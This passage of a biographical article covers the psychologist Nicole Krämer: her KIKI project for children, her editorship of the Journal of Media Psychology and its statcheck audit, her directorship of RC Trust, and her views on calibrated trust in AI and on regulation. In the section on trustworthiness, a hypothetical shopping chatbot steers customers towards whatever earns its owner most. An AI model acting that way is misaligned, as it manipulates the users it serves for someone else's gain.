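KIKI's materials are also meant to teach pre-school children that AI can produce false information and collects private data without their noticing. Szymczyk and Krämer are working on KIKI with the ethicists Jessica Heesen and Ingrid Stapf in Tübingen and the computer scientist Ute Schmid in Bamberg. They involve the children and their teachers in the research, and plan experiments comparing digital and non-digital materials.

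The lesson about false information could go wrong in the same way as the warning to adults. A child who learns that AI makes mistakes might stop believing it even when it is right. The researchers could test this by giving children a mixture of right and wrong AI answers and counting how often they accept each, much as Küper did with the dermatologists.

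## Which editorial, society and leadership posts has she held?

Krämer was editor-in-chief of the *Journal of Media Psychology* from 2015 to 2017 and has directed RC Trust since late 2025. She has also organised conferences and workshops for German media psychologists. She argues publicly that people should trust an AI system only as much as it deserves, and that AI designers and regulators need evidence from psychology.

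### Editing the *Journal of Media Psychology*

Gary Bente, her mentor in Cologne, edited the *Journal of Media Psychology* before her, and the two marked the handover with a joint editorial, *Editor-in-Chief Transition Achievements and Future Plans* (Bente and Kraemer, 2015). The journal's routine work after that included a 2016 issue on political participation and a short text on media use and well-being that she signed with two colleagues (both in dblp's *Journal of Media Psychology, Volume 28*). The biggest change under her editorship was in how the journal chose papers.

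In 2015 Krämer and two other psychologists, Malte Elson and Andrew Przybylski, invited researchers to submit registered reports. Reviewers judge the plan for such a study before anyone collects data. If the plan is sound, the journal accepts the study in principle, and the result plays no part in the final decision. Journals usually decide on a paper after the study is finished, which favours studies that found an effect. Five registered reports came out in a 2017 special issue, on subjects from subtitles in online lectures to cooperative video games. Each team had to plan for at least an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect it was looking for, and to put its data and materials online.

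Krämer also gave the two guest editors space to examine the journal's own record. In *The Science of Technology and Human Behavior*, Elson and Przybylski (2017) reviewed 146 research articles published between the journal's switch to English in 2008 and the spring of 2016, and found none that linked to publicly available data. They then ran statcheck, a program that recalculates p-values from the other numbers in a paper, on 1,036 statistical tests in 98 articles. The reported and recalculated p-values did not match in 129 tests. In 23 of these, in 16 articles, the error changed whether the result counted as significant.

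Random slips should go in both directions about equally often, but in 19 of the 23 cases the reported result was significant and the recalculation did not support it. Some authors may have used one-tailed tests, which can halve the p-value, without saying so. That would be a reporting error, though a milder one than a wrong conclusion.

Small samples were a more general problem. The typical experiment had 107 participants, or about 31 in each condition. If effects in media psychology are as large as the average effect in social psychology, such an experiment has a 38 per cent chance of detecting one, which Elson and Przybylski noted is worse than a coin toss.

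Most of the articles predate Krämer's editorship, but the criticism also applies to her own research. The Los Angeles experiment, with 83 participants, and the one on switching off a robot, with 85, were smaller than the experiments the guest editors criticized. Two of her group's recent studies of AI advice are much larger.

The guest editors announced that the journal would run statcheck on all forthcoming papers. Przybylski told the Oxford Internet Institute that registered reports had become a permanent option for authors, and that he and Elson owed a lot to Krämer. The two men did the audit and wrote it up, while Krämer issued the call with them and published the findings, which were unfavorable to her journal. Whether the new rules reduced errors is an open question, but repeating the audit on the volumes since 2017 could answer it. Krämer has continued to support open science, and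 in 2021 she co-wrote *An Agenda for Open Science in Communication* with 36 others.

Her last editorial as editor-in-chief, written with her editorial assistant German Neubaum, was *Journal of Media Psychology Grows and Develops* (2017). Christoph Klimmt succeeded her, and she stayed on the editorial team for about another year. In *Announcing Changes in JMP's Editorial Team* (2019), Klimmt said farewell to her and welcomed Catalina Toma. He looked back on his three years as editor-in-chief in *JMP Is Moving Forward* (2021).

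Since 2007 she has also co-edited a book series on media psychology for the publisher Kohlhammer. With Stephan Schwan, Dagmar Unz and Monika Suckfüll she edited Kohlhammer's handbook of key terms and concepts in the field, which came out in 2008 and again in 2016. The University of Hohenheim's media psychology reading list, *Literaturempfehlungen des Fachgebiets Medienpsychologie* (2025), still included the handbook.

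### Conferences, networks and committees

Krämer's work for the German Psychological Society (DGPs) began before she had her doctorate. According to her CV at the University of Duisburg-Essen, she joined the society in 1998 and helped organise the first conference of its media psychology section, in Cologne in 2000. She was involved in the section's workshops for doctoral students in 2003, 2005 and 2007, and brought the section's sixth conference to Duisburg-Essen in 2009. The CV lists no elected office in the society.

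Much of her other early service was interdisciplinary. She helped plan the Interdisziplinäres Kolleg, an annual spring school, from 2002 to 2007. In 2005 she led it with H. Mallot on the theme of real, mental and virtual space, and obtained funding for it from the Fritz Thyssen Foundation. From 2005 to 2009 she belonged to a network for early-career researchers at Bielefeld's Center for Interdisciplinary Research, which paid for members to hold an international workshop. She and Kai Vogeley ran a workshop there in 2008 on "theory of mind", the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. Theory of mind has remained a theme in her work on agents, and in 2021 she and Stefan Kopp published a paper on why understanding mental states matters when people and agents communicate.

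Her invitation from the US National Research Council came in 2006. Her first listed project with Nikol Rummel, a DFG network on computer-supported teaching, ran from 2008 to 2010.

At the University of Duisburg-Essen, Krämer is one of the professors' representatives on the faculty council and a member of the ethics committee, according to the staff directory (*Personensuche*).

### Founding and directing RC Trust

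The universities of Bochum, Dortmund and Duisburg-Essen, which cooperate as the University Alliance Ruhr, set up RC Trust in 2022. The center studies how to make intelligent systems trustworthy, especially where safety is at stake, and how people come to trust them. Its four founders were Krämer from psychology, Emmanuel Müller from machine learning, Markus Pauly from statistics and Christof Paar from computer security.

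Krämer had some experience with security, having worked with Bente from 2003 to 2005 on an EU project about whether people accept biometric security systems. In May 2022 she and Müller opened the center's first lecture series, described in *Start of the Lecture Series on Trust in Digital Technologies* (2022) from HGI, Bochum's institute for IT security. Krämer used Shanghai's social scoring system as an example of the tension between digital technology and social acceptance. Müller said that people should not have to accept an application just because it is technically possible, and that the center wanted to help them understand, operate and regulate such technologies.

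The founders of University Alliance Ruhr's center *Trustworthy Data Science and Security* meant to hire twelve more professors within three years. The center now lists nine professors besides the founders. It has also produced research that no single founder's field would cover. In 2024, for example, Krämer, Müller, Magdalena Wischnewski and three others published *In Seal We Trust?*, on whether a certificate makes an AI system seem more trustworthy.

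Krämer is one of RC Trust's four founders and succeeded Emmanuel Müller as its director after he had headed the center from 2022 to October 2025. The center's Scientific Board elected her, the RAR Board confirmed the choice, and RC Trust announced it on 4 November 2025. Müller remains on the Scientific Board. Sources differ on who counts as a "founding director". HGI gave the title to all four founders in 2022, while RC Trust's *Professor Nicole Krämer appointed as new Director, succeeding Professor Emmanuel Müller* (2025) uses it only for Müller.

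### How much trust does a system deserve?

As director, Krämer has compared the spread of AI to "a giant field experiment" in which people meet constantly changing systems in their daily lives. In her statement for the University Alliance Ruhr, she says that machine learning, data science, cybersecurity and psychology must work together to improve the technology and help users trust a system as much as it deserves.

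She had already made the point in an interview with Barbara Steffen. The interview, *Let's Talk AI with Nicole Krämer* (Krämer and Steffen, 2025), defines calibrated trust as how closely a system's abilities match the trustworthiness the user perceives. By this definition, a company that persuades people to trust a poor product makes their trust less well calibrated, even if the product sells.

Markus Langer, a psychologist in Freiburg, uses the word differently. In *Let's Talk AI with Markus Langer*, an interview from the same series, Langer and Steffen (2025) define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. Langer was not replying to Krämer, and the two views are compatible, since someone can be willing to depend on a system that does not deserve it. But the definitions call for different measurements. Researchers can measure willingness to depend on a system by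 asking people about it, but to find out whether their trust is calibrated, they also have to know how good the system is.

That is easy in an experiment where the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. It is much harder with a chatbot that answers questions about tax, medicine and holidays, because it is probably better at some of these than others, and there may be no single level of trust that is right for all of them.

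Ability is also only part of trustworthiness. A shopping chatbot could know every product and still steer customers towards whichever one earns its owner the most. Krämer's definition in the interview mentions only a system's abilities, so it would not cover this problem. Her later statement refers to actual trustworthiness, which can include whose interests a system serves. The distinction matters for her current work outside the university. North Rhine-Westphalia's consumer protection ministry invited her as an expert to an event in Düsseldorf on 12 March 2026 about people who ask chatbots for recommendations and advice, as RC Trust's *When AI Advises Consumers* (2026) reports.

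Even perfectly calibrated trust would not guarantee good decisions. A dermatologist in Küper's experiment who knew exactly how often the AI was wrong would still not have known which of its ratings to reject without information about the individual case. In the interview, Krämer defines explainability as a system's ability to communicate the basics of how its algorithms work. Such an explanation can help people decide how far to trust a system in general, but it may be of little help in judging whether a particular piece of advice is wrong.

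### Psychology in the design and regulation of AI

Krämer also argues publicly that psychologists should have a say in how companies build AI and how governments regulate it. She and Rummel planned a DGPs conference on the subject, *Designing Human-Centered AI*, held in Berlin on 18 June 2026. Rummel heads a research programme on educational technologies and AI at the research institute CAIS. CAIS, RC Trust and the University Alliance Ruhr supported the event. The organisers wanted politicians, officials, AI researchers and campaigners to attend as well as psychologists. CAIS's *Psychology and AI* (2026) cited two European laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, as part of the reason for the conference.

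The two organisers opened the conference by explaining why designers of AI need psychological theories and findings. The sessions covered education, work and health, and the former health minister Karl Lauterbach spoke about AI in medicine. In its account of the day, RC Trust (2026) says that no single design principle or law can make AI human-centered, and that doing so takes evidence about matters such as trust, motivation, bias and vulnerability. That position is reasonable but very general, and it does not identify a rule that legislators should change.

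Krämer's own publications are more concrete evidence of this, because several test measures that regulators like. Besides the study of certificates, she has co-written papers on labels that disclose the targeting of political advertisements (*Empty Transparency?*, 2023) and on whether shorter privacy policies help people make decisions (*The shorter the better?*, 2020). Lawyers can write a rule that requires a label or a seal, but finding out how people respond to one takes an experiment. For example, if a seal made people trust every certified system equally, they could trust the weaker ones too much.

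The AI Act's provisions on human oversight mention the danger that people will rely too much on a high-risk system, but not the danger that they will rely too little. The dermatologists in the experiment rejected most of the good advice they needed. If doctors behave the same way in clinics, a warning against over-reliance could make their diagnoses worse.
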